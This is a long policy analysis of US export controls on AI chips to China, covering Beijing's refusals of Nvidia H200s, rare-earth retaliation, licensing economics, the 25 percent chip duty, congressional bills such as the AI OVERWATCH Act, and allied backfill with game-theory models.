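China may also be restricting the chips to gain bargaining power. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, and within months President Trump offered the much more powerful H200. HotHardware suggests that the January restrictions may have been meant to strengthen China's negotiating position again. But the H200 decision also followed a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia, so the earlier refusal may not have caused it. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that China had asked Washington to relax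 its controls on high-bandwidth memory. If Beijing most wants memory, it may be bargaining for parts that would help Huawei improve its own chips rather than for better chips from Nvidia.

Chinese companies could also get computing power without importing chips. They had been training models remotely in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. This made it easier for Beijing to refuse the H200, because the companies that most needed American chips could rent them abroad, but it does not explain why Beijing wanted to refuse.

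China's reaction to the November 2026 US rule on remote access suggests that this foreign computing power matters to it. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Beijing was thus protesting against limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips elsewhere while holding back approval for hundreds of thousands of them in Hong Kong. But governments often protest against foreign restrictions on principle, and the ministries did not say in these statements how much computing power China would lose.

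The explanations overlap, but they predict different decisions over the next year or two.

| Main motive | What Beijing would probably do |
|---|---|
| Protecting domestic chipmakers | Tighten import limits as Chinese output grows, even if Washington offers better chips |
| Fear of surveillance | Keep American chips out of sensitive sites during shortages, but accept more elsewhere after technical inspections |
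| Fear of a cut-off | Allow more imports if Washington makes a credible long-term promise of supply |
| Bargaining | Allow large imports soon after a US concession on better chips or memory |
| Computing power abroad | Allow more H200s when Chinese companies can rent less abroad |

The remote access rule will provide an early test of Beijing's motives. Foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a US licence. If many of them lose Chinese customers and Beijing then admits the H200s in Hong Kong, access to computing power abroad was probably an important reason for its earlier refusals. If Beijing still keeps the chips out despite a worse shortage, protectionism becomes a more likely explanation. New shipments would be a poor guide because Nvidia has stopped them.

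Congress may provide another test of Beijing's motives by banning sales of Blackwell chips for at least 18 months, which would leave Beijing with less to gain by holding out for them. If Beijing has refused the H200 mainly to get Blackwells, it should then start accepting H200s, but if it wants to protect Huawei, it would have no reason to change its policy.

On the evidence so far, China's main motive is most likely to protect its domestic chip industry, and rented computing power made the restrictions easier to bear. Much of that evidence comes from unnamed sources, and Beijing may have had different reasons for rejecting the H20 and the H200.

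### China's export licences for rare earths

China also requires export licences for goods that other countries need. Its strongest position is in rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets for car motors, weapons and factory machinery. China refines about nine tenths of the world's supply.

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and of magnets that contain them. Some foreign carmakers soon stopped production because they could not get magnets. When the United States agreed in July to license sales of the H20 AI chip to China again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of a deal over those magnets.

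China announced much wider controls on 9 October 2025. Companies anywhere in the world would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the value. Like the US foreign direct product rule, this rule would have covered goods made abroad. China also planned to review applications case by case when the materials were for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. After Trump and Xi met on 30 October, Beijing suspended the new rules for a year but kept the licensing system it had introduced in April.

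### The October 2026 draft on AI technology

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 14 would be banned and 26 restricted, and 23 of the 40 concern AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government functions. It also covers methods for designing AI chips whose components are stacked or placed side by side on a shared base.

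The draft would apply when a company deploys a model overseas that contains restricted technology, but not when foreign customers use the model through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore keep selling a customer in Brazil access to a model hosted in Shanghai, but might need a licence to install the same model in a Brazilian data centre. A separate rule requiring advance registration took effect on the day of the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026).

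Chinese officials describe the revision as routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The revision came a month before the US remote access rule, so it was not a response to that rule. Still, a final version would give Beijing another set of licences to delay or refuse in a dispute.

These controls would give China less leverage over the United States than rare earths do. American AI developers have their own models and chip designs, while a factory that runs out of rare-earth magnets may have to stop work. Much of the harm would fall on Chinese AI companies that want to expand abroad. They already have trouble importing American chips, and could need their own government's permission to install some of their products overseas.

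### How retaliation changes a US licence decision

The possibility of Chinese retaliation adds a cost to refusing a licence. In the earlier model, the US government should approve a sale when its total benefit exceeds the harm it causes. With retaliation, the condition becomes

total benefit + (p × R) > harm × (1 − s)

Here *R* is the loss the United States would suffer from Chinese retaliation, and *p* is how much a refusal raises the probability of that retaliation. As before, *s* is the share of the computing power that the buyer would have obtained anyway.

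In the invented example with few substitutes, the sale had a total benefit of $6 million and caused $18 million of harm, so the government should have refused it. Suppose a refusal makes Chinese retaliation 5 percentage points more likely, and retaliation would cost American manufacturers $300 million. Refusal then has an expected cost of $15 million. Approval avoids that cost, so its benefit rises to $21 million, which exceeds the unchanged $18 million of harm.

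Most of the companies that retaliation would hurt do not apply for chip licences. Nvidia has no reason to consider a carmaker's lost production when it decides whether to apply, and BIS may not know which factories are short of magnets. To take retaliation into account in its licence decisions, BIS therefore needs information from industries that don't buy AI chips.

The value of *p* also depends on whether Beijing wants the chips. China has little reason to punish Washington for refusing to license H200s that Beijing would block anyway, so such a refusal would probably provoke little retaliation. Washington would probably face more retaliation for limiting access to rented computing power, which China has explicitly threatened to answer with countermeasures, or for controlling the memory and tools that Huawei needs.

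Retaliation also hurts China. Each time it withholds rare earths, foreign companies have more reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere, much as US controls encourage Chinese companies to replace American chips. But if Washington approves chip sales whenever Beijing threatens the US supply of magnets, Beijing will learn that threats work. The US government then has to weigh the immediate benefit of granting a licence against the likelihood of more threats later.

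## The licensing government's own competing interests

No single official in Washington weighs the benefit of a chip sale against the harm and then decides. The Commerce Department both promotes American exports and restricts them. The president negotiates trade deals with China, whose computing power the chip rules limit, and since January 2026 the government has charged 25 percent on the chips it lets China buy. BIS may therefore approve or refuse a sale for reasons that have little to do with security.

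### Five aims inside one government

The Bureau of Industry and Security says its mission is to advance "national security, foreign policy, and economic objectives". When it announced the November 2026 rule on remote access, it committed the United States in a single sentence both to spreading American technology around the world and to keeping sensitive technology from threatening the country's security. Other parts of the government more clearly favor one of these goals over the other.

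| Aim | Who mainly pursues it | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting China's computing power | BIS licensing staff; the Departments of War, State and Energy; the House Foreign Affairs Committee | Refusals, caps and checks on users |
| Selling American technology | Commerce Department leaders; White House AI advisers | Approvals |
| Revenue | The president, who set the charge; the Treasury, which receives it | Approvals for chips that pass through the United States |
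| Bargaining with China | The president; Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Keeping licences available as concessions |
| Good relations with large companies | The president | Approvals, or a delay to stricter rules |

The Departments of War, State and Energy review licence applications alongside Commerce, and a department that opposes a decision can appeal it, ultimately to the president. The appeal is a useful check when the president has no stake in the outcome, but Trump had announced the H200 sales himself, so a War Department official who opposed a sale would have been appealing to him to block something he had promised.

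Bargaining can conflict with both security and exports. A concession has value only while the government can still grant or withhold it, so negotiators want chip policy to stay flexible, while security officials and chipmakers planning products would usually prefer it to be stable. Lutnick described the return of the H20 in July 2025 as part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. When Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Senate Democrats pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

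### How an export fee became an import duty

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application. The government has tried twice to collect money from chip sales to China despite these bans.

Washington's first attempt to take a share of chip export revenue was informal. In August 2025, a few weeks after the government agreed to license the H20 again, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from the chips they sold in China, in effect paying for permission to export. Trump told reporters that he had asked Jensen Huang for 20 percent and settled for 15. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation to implement the arrangement.

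The second attempt has a firmer legal form because the laboratory test in the January 2026 rule brings the chips into the United States, where the government can tax them on arrival. IAPS explains that this lets the government present an export fee as an import tariff.

| | Arrangement of August 2025 | Duty of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 15% of revenue from sales in China | 25% of the value of the imported chips |
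| Chips | Nvidia H20, AMD MI308 | Nvidia H200, AMD MI325X |
| Legal form | Agreement with two companies | Presidential proclamation on imports |
| When the charge arises | On a sale to a Chinese customer | When the chip enters the United States |
| Possible revenue | About $7.5 million on Nvidia's H20 sales from August to October 2025 | At most about $6.75 billion, according to IAPS |

IAPS doubts that the duty would survive a legal challenge, because federal courts have disapproved of novel uses of tariff powers. The exemptions for domestic use make the duty harder to defend, because a court could decide that a duty only on chips about to leave the country is in effect an export tax. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a federal harbour charge on exported cargo. The charge was a tax because, like the chip duty, it rose with the value of the goods rather than with the cost of the port's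 services.

A court can rule on whether the duty is lawful only if someone sues. Nvidia and AMD pay the duty, but they also gain from a policy that lets them sell to China, so IAPS considers them unlikely to challenge it. The duty could therefore last for years without a ruling.

### Whether the money changes decisions

IAPS's ceiling of $6.75 billion equals a 25 percent duty on 900,000 H200s at $30,000 each. The duty on the whole initial allowance could therefore raise at most 0.13 percent of a year's federal tax revenue, which was about $5.23 trillion in 2025.

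Actual receipts are harder to estimate because the duty is due when a chip enters the United States, not when a Chinese customer receives it. Nvidia's licensed sales to China between May and October 2026 came to less than $3.3 billion, which would yield at most about $0.8 billion in duty. The roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong could add as much as $4.5 billion if they all passed through the United States. In that case, most of the money would come from chips that Beijing has not let into the mainland.

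Such sums hardly matter to the federal budget, but they could still influence the people who decide. The duty goes to the Treasury, not BIS, so a licensing officer gains nothing from it, though the president can show voters the revenue. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, Trump wrote on social media that the charge on H200 sales "will be paid to the United States of America". The government can announce how much it has collected from approved sales, but it has no comparable figure for the harm it prevented by refusing others.

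Officials may also overestimate how much the country gains from the duty. The United States gains if Nvidia passes the duty on to Chinese buyers, but if Nvidia has to absorb it, the money only moves from Nvidia to the Treasury.

The licensing rule reserves case-by-case review for chips routed through the United States, where they are taxed, and this is the best evidence that revenue shaped the rule. An approved laboratory in Taiwan could measure a chip's speed as well as an American one, though BIS can argue that it supervises laboratories more easily at home. The revenue probably affected how chips reach China more than how many BIS approved.

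### The licence records of November 2026

BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish information about Nvidia's and AMD's applications to export chips to China. The committee calls this the most detailed public disclosure in the act's history.

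J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) gives the exact totals from a BIS summary dated 11 May 2026. Companies asked to sell 3,444,160 chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications. The approval rate was

879,868 ÷ 3,444,160 = 25.5%

| Stage | Chips | Share of chips requested | Share of chips approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 3,444,160 | 100% | – |
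| Approved | 879,868 | 25.5% | 100% |
| Approved for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD | 272,000 | 7.9% | 30.9% |
| H200s in mainland China by mid-November, rough upper estimate | 100,000 | 2.9% | 11.4% |

The approval rate of one in four is weak evidence that BIS was strict, because BIS was working under a cap. Estimates by CNAS and IAPS imply a limit of 900,000 to 1,050,000 chips by May, so BIS had approved 84 to 98 percent of what the rule probably allowed. A bureau trying to approve as many chips as possible would have had a similar approval rate. The requested total may also exaggerate demand, if several sellers applied to supply the same buyer or applicants asked for more than they expected to get. Some of the chips that BIS had not approved by 11 May may have been awaiting a decision.

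The largest request the committee highlighted was for 445,000 H200s for Tencent, about half the estimated ceiling for all of China. Nvidia filed it on 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump announced the sales and almost four weeks before BIS published the conditions.

Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists the approvals for four companies: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Companies on that list account for at least 31 percent of the approved chips, and possibly more, because other approved buyers may be on it too. However, Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the Pentagon added some of the buyers only after BIS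 had cleared their licences. BIS could not have considered those designations when it cleared the licences, but it could have considered the ties to the armed forces that later led to them.

The records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records do not confirm any deliveries. Beijing's import restrictions explain much of the gap between approvals and deliveries, so the low number of chips in mainland China is weak evidence that BIS was careful.

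Mast's committee sees the records as proof that BIS approved chips for companies with military ties, and that some of the approved applications named possible smuggling fronts. The Commerce Department answered that it follows the January rule and its security requirements. Nvidia said the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". Neither reply explains how BIS concluded that Tencent or Alibaba would keep the chips from military users. The approved volumes were small compared with what companies had requested, but they equalled more than nine months of China's own output at the estimated 2026 rate.

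### Pressure on the licensing staff

Under Secretary Kessler has to do two jobs that conflict. He heads the bureau that must turn down harmful sales, and he has publicly defended selling H200s to China.

The Information's report that he pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals relies on three unnamed people, and pressure to work faster is not always improper, since exporters can reasonably complain when applications are delayed for months. Overriding other agencies' objections, which a summary of the article also describes, is more serious, because those agencies are there to catch risks that a bureau inside the Commerce Department might discount. Haste also does more damage in an office that has lost many of its specialists and has more work under the January rule.

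The licence records can't settle the matter, because they end in May and The Information describes pressure in the months before November. They also give only chip totals. A fair test would need the dates on which each department received an application, objected to it, and lost or dropped the objection. Mast, or the Democrats who take over the House committees in January 2027, could ask BIS for those dates.

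### Lobbying the president

Chipmakers lobby Congress as well as BIS, but the president can overrule the bureau and veto a bill. In 2025 Nvidia led the effort, with White House backing, to remove the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). In September 2026, Mills reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD were again lobbying the administration, this time to remove or weaken the chip provisions of the next defence bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked Trump to confirm that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would not take part in the negotiations.

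Trump has supported Huang personally as well as politically. Huang resigned in November amid allegations that Nvidia chips had reached China unlawfully, but was chief executive again by the end of the month. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that Trump had vouched for him.

That closeness did not protect Nvidia in Congress. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported on 10 November that the allegations had improved the chances of three chip bills. Faisal recounts that when Huang testified on 3 December, Republican Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to fight an earlier bill that it now claimed to support. Huang said he did not recall the comment that Banks attributed to him.

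### Why reversals weaken controls

US policy on AI chips changed direction at least six times between January 2025, when the government issued the AI Diffusion Rule, and November 2026, when it restricted remote access. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* noted in August that the administration drafting the remote access rule had set out to undo its predecessor's controls.

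Frequent rule changes encourage companies to lobby, because it always seems possible to influence the next decision. At Nvidia's usual gross margin, its $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China between August and October 2026 produced about $1.8 billion of gross profit. A $5 million campaign would pay for itself if it raised the chance of one more such quarter by 0.3 percentage points. Nvidia could have sold many of those chips elsewhere. If only a tenth of the profit depended on China, the campaign would have to raise the chance by about 3 points, which is still a small increase. Companies would have far less reason to lobby if they believed the rules would hold for ten years whatever they spent.

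Buyers respond to changing export rules by stockpiling. If a Chinese company needs 100 American chips a year and the US government allows unlimited sales one year and none the next, the company can buy 200 chips in the first year. It pays some interest for buying early and has slightly older chips in the second year, but it loses almost no computing power. A steady limit of 50 chips a year would deny it half of what it needs, even though that policy sounds more lenient than a ban. Chinese companies have already stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory.

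The cap in the January rule makes stockpiling harder, but it sets no annual limit, so a buyer with enough money could take its whole share at once.

Some changes to the rules are necessary, because BIS had to revise its first rule after Nvidia designed chips to avoid it, and any fixed limit on chip speed goes out of date as chips improve. The harmful changes are those that a company can obtain by lobbying or that Beijing can obtain by withholding magnets.

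### Moving the drafting out of Commerce

The tax credits that Bloomfield and Gordon propose would reduce chipmakers' motive to lobby. Other remedies would change who decides. The administration tried one in November 2026, when the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy, wrote the remote access rule that BIS issued.

Accounts differ on what prompted the rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The Information's August article shows that drafting began months earlier, so the scandal can explain at most the timing and perhaps some of the contents. Morrison Foerster adds that lawyers had expected only some of the changes, and that the administration faced predictions of intense congressional oversight.

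Neither the Treasury nor the National Security Council has the task of promoting chip exports, which is an advantage of having them write the rule instead of the Commerce Department. Their rule was stricter than what came before. It restricts a business that American chipmakers profit from, since Nvidia sells to the foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

The Treasury and the National Security Council also have conflicts of interest. The Treasury receives the 25 percent duty, and its secretary has led trade talks with China. The National Security Council works directly for the president, so it offers little protection against a president who wants to trade chips for something else. BIS still has to interpret and enforce a rule it did not write, with the same limited staff. The rule is also interim, and the government can amend it after comments close in January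 2027, which gives companies another decision to lobby over.

### Congressional review under the AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress can make a policy harder to reverse by making it law. Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would set two limits on chip performance. Chips above the lower limit would need a licence, and the government could not license chips above the higher one for China and other countries of concern. For chips between the two limits, Congress could block a licence by passing a joint resolution. Mast compared this to how Congress reviews sales of military equipment to foreign governments.

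The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, said that version would keep Blackwell chips from China for at least two years. The version in the defence bill would do so for at least 18 months. Faisal reports that it gives Congress 30 days to block a licence and covers Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad.

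The White House objected early. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a post on X arguing that the bill would handicap the president's ability to position the United States against China. The bill would indeed constrain Trump, who could not offer Beijing Blackwell chips while the ban lasted. That is a loss if the benefits of what Beijing would have given in return would have outweighed the harm done by the chips. It could also be an advantage, because Beijing has less reason to threaten American factories over a concession the president has no power to make.

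Darrell Issa, a Republican on the committee who voted "present", worried that the review would hold up production. He said that "Congress is not a good regulator" and wanted the review moved to the start of the application process. A 30-day delay is about 2 percent of the four years for which an AI chip stays useful to a leading developer, so the buyer would lose little. Nvidia could lose more, because it might have to hold the chips in stock for the extra month. At $30,000 a chip, Tencent's 150,000 approved chips are worth $4.5 billion.

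Congress's power to block licences is weak because a joint resolution needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two thirds of both houses to override a veto. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for decades and has never stopped a sale with it. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Trump vetoed all three. A president who has promised a chip sale would probably veto a resolution against it too.

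The review would still give Congress information in time to use it. Mast published BIS's totals six months after the bureau compiled them. Under the act, members would have learned of a large licence for Tencent before the chips could leave and could have questioned officials about it in public. BIS approved 21 applications in about five months, roughly one a week, which a committee's staff could handle. But members might not pay attention once the subject left the news.

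The outright ban on Blackwell sales would do more to stabilise policy, because a president could not lift it without Congress. It has advanced considerably since the committee vote. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that Banks had added the act to the Senate's version of the defence bill. By October the full House had passed its own version, which *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared with the Senate committee's text. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, giving them the last approval they needed to enter the final text (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

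| Bill | Main effect | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block other licences | In the House's final defence bill on 9 December 2026; not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or stock checks for exported AI chips | Same |
| MATCH Act | Restricts foreign chipmaking equipment for China | Same |
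| GAIN AI Act | Gives American buyers priority | Removed from the previous year's defence bill |
| Meeks's bill of December 2025 | Bans sales of H200s and better chips to countries of concern | No committee vote by the January 2026 session |
| Moylan's reporting bill | Requires an annual report on China's AI capabilities | Approved by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, 47–0, in January 2026 |

The Business Times reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days. Both houses still had to vote on it, and Trump then had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so attaching measures to this one is a safe way to pass them when they might fail alone.

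None of the three bills now in the defence bill would ban the H200. BIS could keep licensing it, and the president could keep trading those licences for other things, subject to the 30-day review. If Trump signs the bill in December 2026, the ban on Blackwells could end as early as June 2028. Because that date would be known from the start, chipmakers could plan their lobbying around it and Chinese companies could have their orders ready.

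## Allied suppliers and the sales they could take over

When the US government stops an American company from selling to China, a company in another country may make the sale instead. This is called *backfill*, and it can mean that the United States loses revenue without keeping the goods from China. It can easily happen with memory chips. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* reports that the Chinese government banned Micron's products from critical infrastructure in 2023 and that Micron intends to stop supplying server chips to China. Samsung and SK Hynix make the same kinds of memory and could fill the orders, as they could if the US government had banned the sales.

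No allied company sells a competitor to Nvidia's H200 in similar numbers, and the foreign direct product rule stops TSMC from freely making one for a Chinese customer. Allies could mainly take over sales of chipmaking tools and memory. Huawei and its suppliers need both, so allied sales of them affect how soon Chinese chips can replace American ones.

### Why each supplier wants the others to restrict

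Suppose the United States and one ally both make a tool that China cannot. If neither sells it to China, each gains 6 in security (the numbers here are invented). If both sell, they share the market and each earns 4. If only one sells, it earns 7, and the other gains nothing because China gets the tool anyway.

| | Ally restricts | Ally sells |
|---|---|---|
| United States restricts | 6, 6 | 0, 7 |
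| United States sells | 7, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both countries do better if both restrict sales than if both sell. But each gets more by selling, whatever the other does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the other restricts, and 4 instead of 0 if the other sells. Unless they can hold each other to a promise to restrict, both will sell.

Joint restriction is stable if the security gain exceeds a lone seller's profit. If the gain were 8 instead of 6, neither country would want to break an agreement to restrict. They would still need the agreement, because a country that expects the other to sell gains nothing by restricting alone.

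An agreement can also last because the countries face the same choice every year. Suppose that if one country sells, the other starts selling the next year and never stops. Breaking the agreement then gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. If *d* is the value a country puts on next year's payoff as a fraction of this year's, it will keep the agreement when

d ≥ (7 − 6) ÷ (7 − 4) = 1/3

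Most governments probably look far enough ahead to meet that condition, but it assumes that they discover a sale within a year.

Allies may also value the security gain less than Washington does. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article comparing today's controls with those of the Cold War, argues that the United States has more at stake in the military competition with China, while Europe and East Asia have more at stake in trade. If an ally's security gain is only 3, it would prefer that both countries sell. The United States could then pay the ally between 1 and 2 a year to restrict, which would leave each country better off than if both sold. Or it could threaten the ally with a penalty of more than 4 for selling alone.

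China can threaten penalties too. Its ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, warned that closer Dutch alignment with US controls would have consequences and that "China won't just swallow this".

### What the allies supply and what their laws allow

| Supplier | Main products | Exposure to China | Powers to restrict exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | Nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 | Can license chosen goods; has no list of restricted buyers |
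| Japan | Chipmaking tools from Tokyo Electron, Canon and Nikon; chemicals | Fast growth in tool exports to China after 2022 | Can license chosen goods; buyer list covers weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| South Korea | Memory from SK Hynix and Samsung | Both companies have memory factories in China | Can license chosen goods and some buyers; can block transfers of industrial technology |
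| Taiwan | TSMC's chip manufacturing | About 38% of China's chip imports in 2024 | Can license chosen goods and some buyers; limits its citizens' and companies' work for Chinese chipmakers |

The payoff table assumes that both countries make the same tool, which isn't true of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only ASML makes them, so no other company can take over the sales when the Dutch government refuses to let ASML sell them. ASML has never shipped one to China. The Netherlands has also restricted some of ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines since 2023, but Chinese factories can still buy others.

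CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* finds that allies can restrict a product on their own but have few ways to control it abroad or to target a particular buyer. European Union law lets member states control unlisted goods on public security grounds, and the Dutch government used that power to control chipmaking tools in June 2023. Japan used a 1949 trade law to require licences for 23 types of tool. Neither country has an equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule. In early 2025, CSIS found no ally that had publicly restricted Chinese chip and AI companies in the way the US Entity List does, though Taiwan added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its own list that June.

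Japan had no such rule in 2019, when it began to require individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea. Japanese companies were therefore able to move production legally to their South Korean subsidiaries, and their customers still got the chemicals.

Allies cannot easily close these gaps through the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 42-country forum that coordinates controls on goods with military uses. Adding an item requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take three years. The founding document also rules out targeting any particular state.

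Weak laws explain only part of the difference between American and allied controls. The Dutch and Japanese governments already had the powers they used in 2023, but they acted months after Washington. They announced their plans in March, and the rules took effect in July in Japan and in September in the Netherlands. Chinese companies used the interval to stock up. In June and July 2023, China imported $5 billion worth of chipmaking equipment, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

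### ITIF's model of a full break with China

ITIF estimated how much foreign companies could gain if American chip companies lost all their sales to China. China bought $151.3 billion of chips in 2024, and American companies supplied 50.7 percent of them, so the American companies would lose about $77 billion in the first year. ITIF split that loss by type of chip and allocated it to the remaining producers in proportion to their 2022 shares of the world market. For example, if American companies had 60 percent of a market, South Korean companies 30 percent and Taiwanese companies 10 percent, the South Korean companies would get three quarters of the lost American sales and the Taiwanese companies one quarter.

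| First-year change in sales, billions of dollars | All chips | Logic chips | Memory chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −76.7 | −26.3 | −20.1 |
| South Korea | +20.6 | +2.3 | +16.1 |
| European Union | +15.3 | +6.8 | +0.1 |
| Taiwan | +14.1 | +8.3 | +1.1 |
| Japan | +12.3 | +3.0 | +1.9 |
| Mainland China | +9.1 | +3.8 | +0.8 |
| Others | +5.3 | +2.3 | +0.1 |

If the United States banned sales and its allies did not, suppliers in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would together take 81 percent of the sales that US companies lost, while Chinese companies would take only 12 percent. If these figures are right, the ban would benefit allied suppliers such as Samsung far more than Chinese ones such as Huawei.

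The model assumes complete backfill, because the gains add up to exactly what American companies lose. This corresponds to *s* = 1 in the earlier licensing model, where *s* is the share of the goods that the buyer would have obtained anyway. ITIF also assumes that the US government does not use the foreign direct product rule, its main tool for preventing backfill. Foreign factories would also need enough spare capacity to fill the orders, which memory makers lack in the current shortage.

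Taiwan's gain is especially doubtful. The model counts a chip that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes as an American sale. If Nvidia loses the order, TSMC loses the manufacturing work and may not find a Taiwanese chip designer to replace Nvidia.

ITIF concludes that the US government should keep chip export controls to a minimum. It warns that American companies would cut research spending by about $14 billion, assuming they kept spending 17.7 percent of their revenue on research. But the companies affected by the 2022 controls raised their research spending afterward, which gives reason to doubt that research spending always falls with revenue.

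The estimate also covers every kind of semiconductor, including the sensors in cars and the memory in phones, so it is weak evidence about AI chips. ITIF presents the full break as hypothetical. In its mildest scenario, where the United States blocks sales only to listed Chinese companies, the loss is $7.7 billion.

### What happened to allied exports

Trade data show how much allies gained from the controls that Washington actually imposed. In *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) examined monthly exports from the United States and six other suppliers between January 2017 and August 2024. They covered 32 product categories, from silicon wafers to finished chips and the machines that make them. The United States imposed controls on some of these categories in four waves between June 2020 and November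 2023.

The economists measured how exports of the controlled products to China changed after each wave. They compared that change with changes in exports of the same products to other countries and in exports to China of chip products the United States had not controlled.

| Exports to China of products under US controls | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Chips from the United States | −22% to −36% |
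| Equipment from the United States | No clear change |
| Chips from the six other suppliers | No clear change on average |
| Equipment from the six other suppliers | +66% |
| Equipment from the European Union | +139% |
| Equipment from Singapore | +94% |
| Equipment from Japan | +65% |
| Equipment from Taiwan | −38% |
| Chips from Taiwan | −26% |

The 66 percent rise in equipment exports was worth about $11.5 billion a year. Under the standard assumption that exports grow by 5 percent for every 1 percent fall in cost, the US controls helped foreign toolmakers as much as a 13 percent subsidy would have.

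China was building chip factories quickly with state money, and foreign toolmakers captured most of the growth in equipment sales. American equipment exports did not clearly fall, so this was not backfill in the simplest sense, but American companies would probably have had a larger share of the growth without the controls. Some of the purchases were stockpiling by Chinese buyers who expected Dutch and Japanese restrictions, which adds to sales one year and may reduce them later.

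The size of the effect is also uncertain, partly because Beijing may have subsidised the same tools that Washington restricted. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in Chinese demand for broader groups of products, the estimated rise in equipment exports fell to about 37 percent, though it remained statistically significant. Their trade categories also mix advanced machines with older ones, so the figures don't measure how much the extra equipment helped China make AI chips.

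The economists found that Taiwan's exports of both chips and equipment fell, contrary to ITIF's model. They attribute this to Taiwan's close ties with the American chip industry. The foreign direct product rule, which ITIF left out, probably contributed as well. US controls reduced allied sales where Washington could apply them to the foreign producer, and allied sales grew elsewhere.

### How CoCom held together and came apart

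The United States and its allies dealt with the same problem during the Cold War. In 1949 they set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, and they met in Paris to negotiate lists of restricted goods. CoCom was never based on a treaty, because some governments preferred not to draw attention to their discrimination against Soviet trade.

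CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, when members kept the list short and limited to goods of real military value. They also faced a common enemy that bought relatively little from them. In the payoff table, this means a large security gain and a small profit from selling alone. Today's allies disagree more about how dangerous China is, and they trade with it far more.

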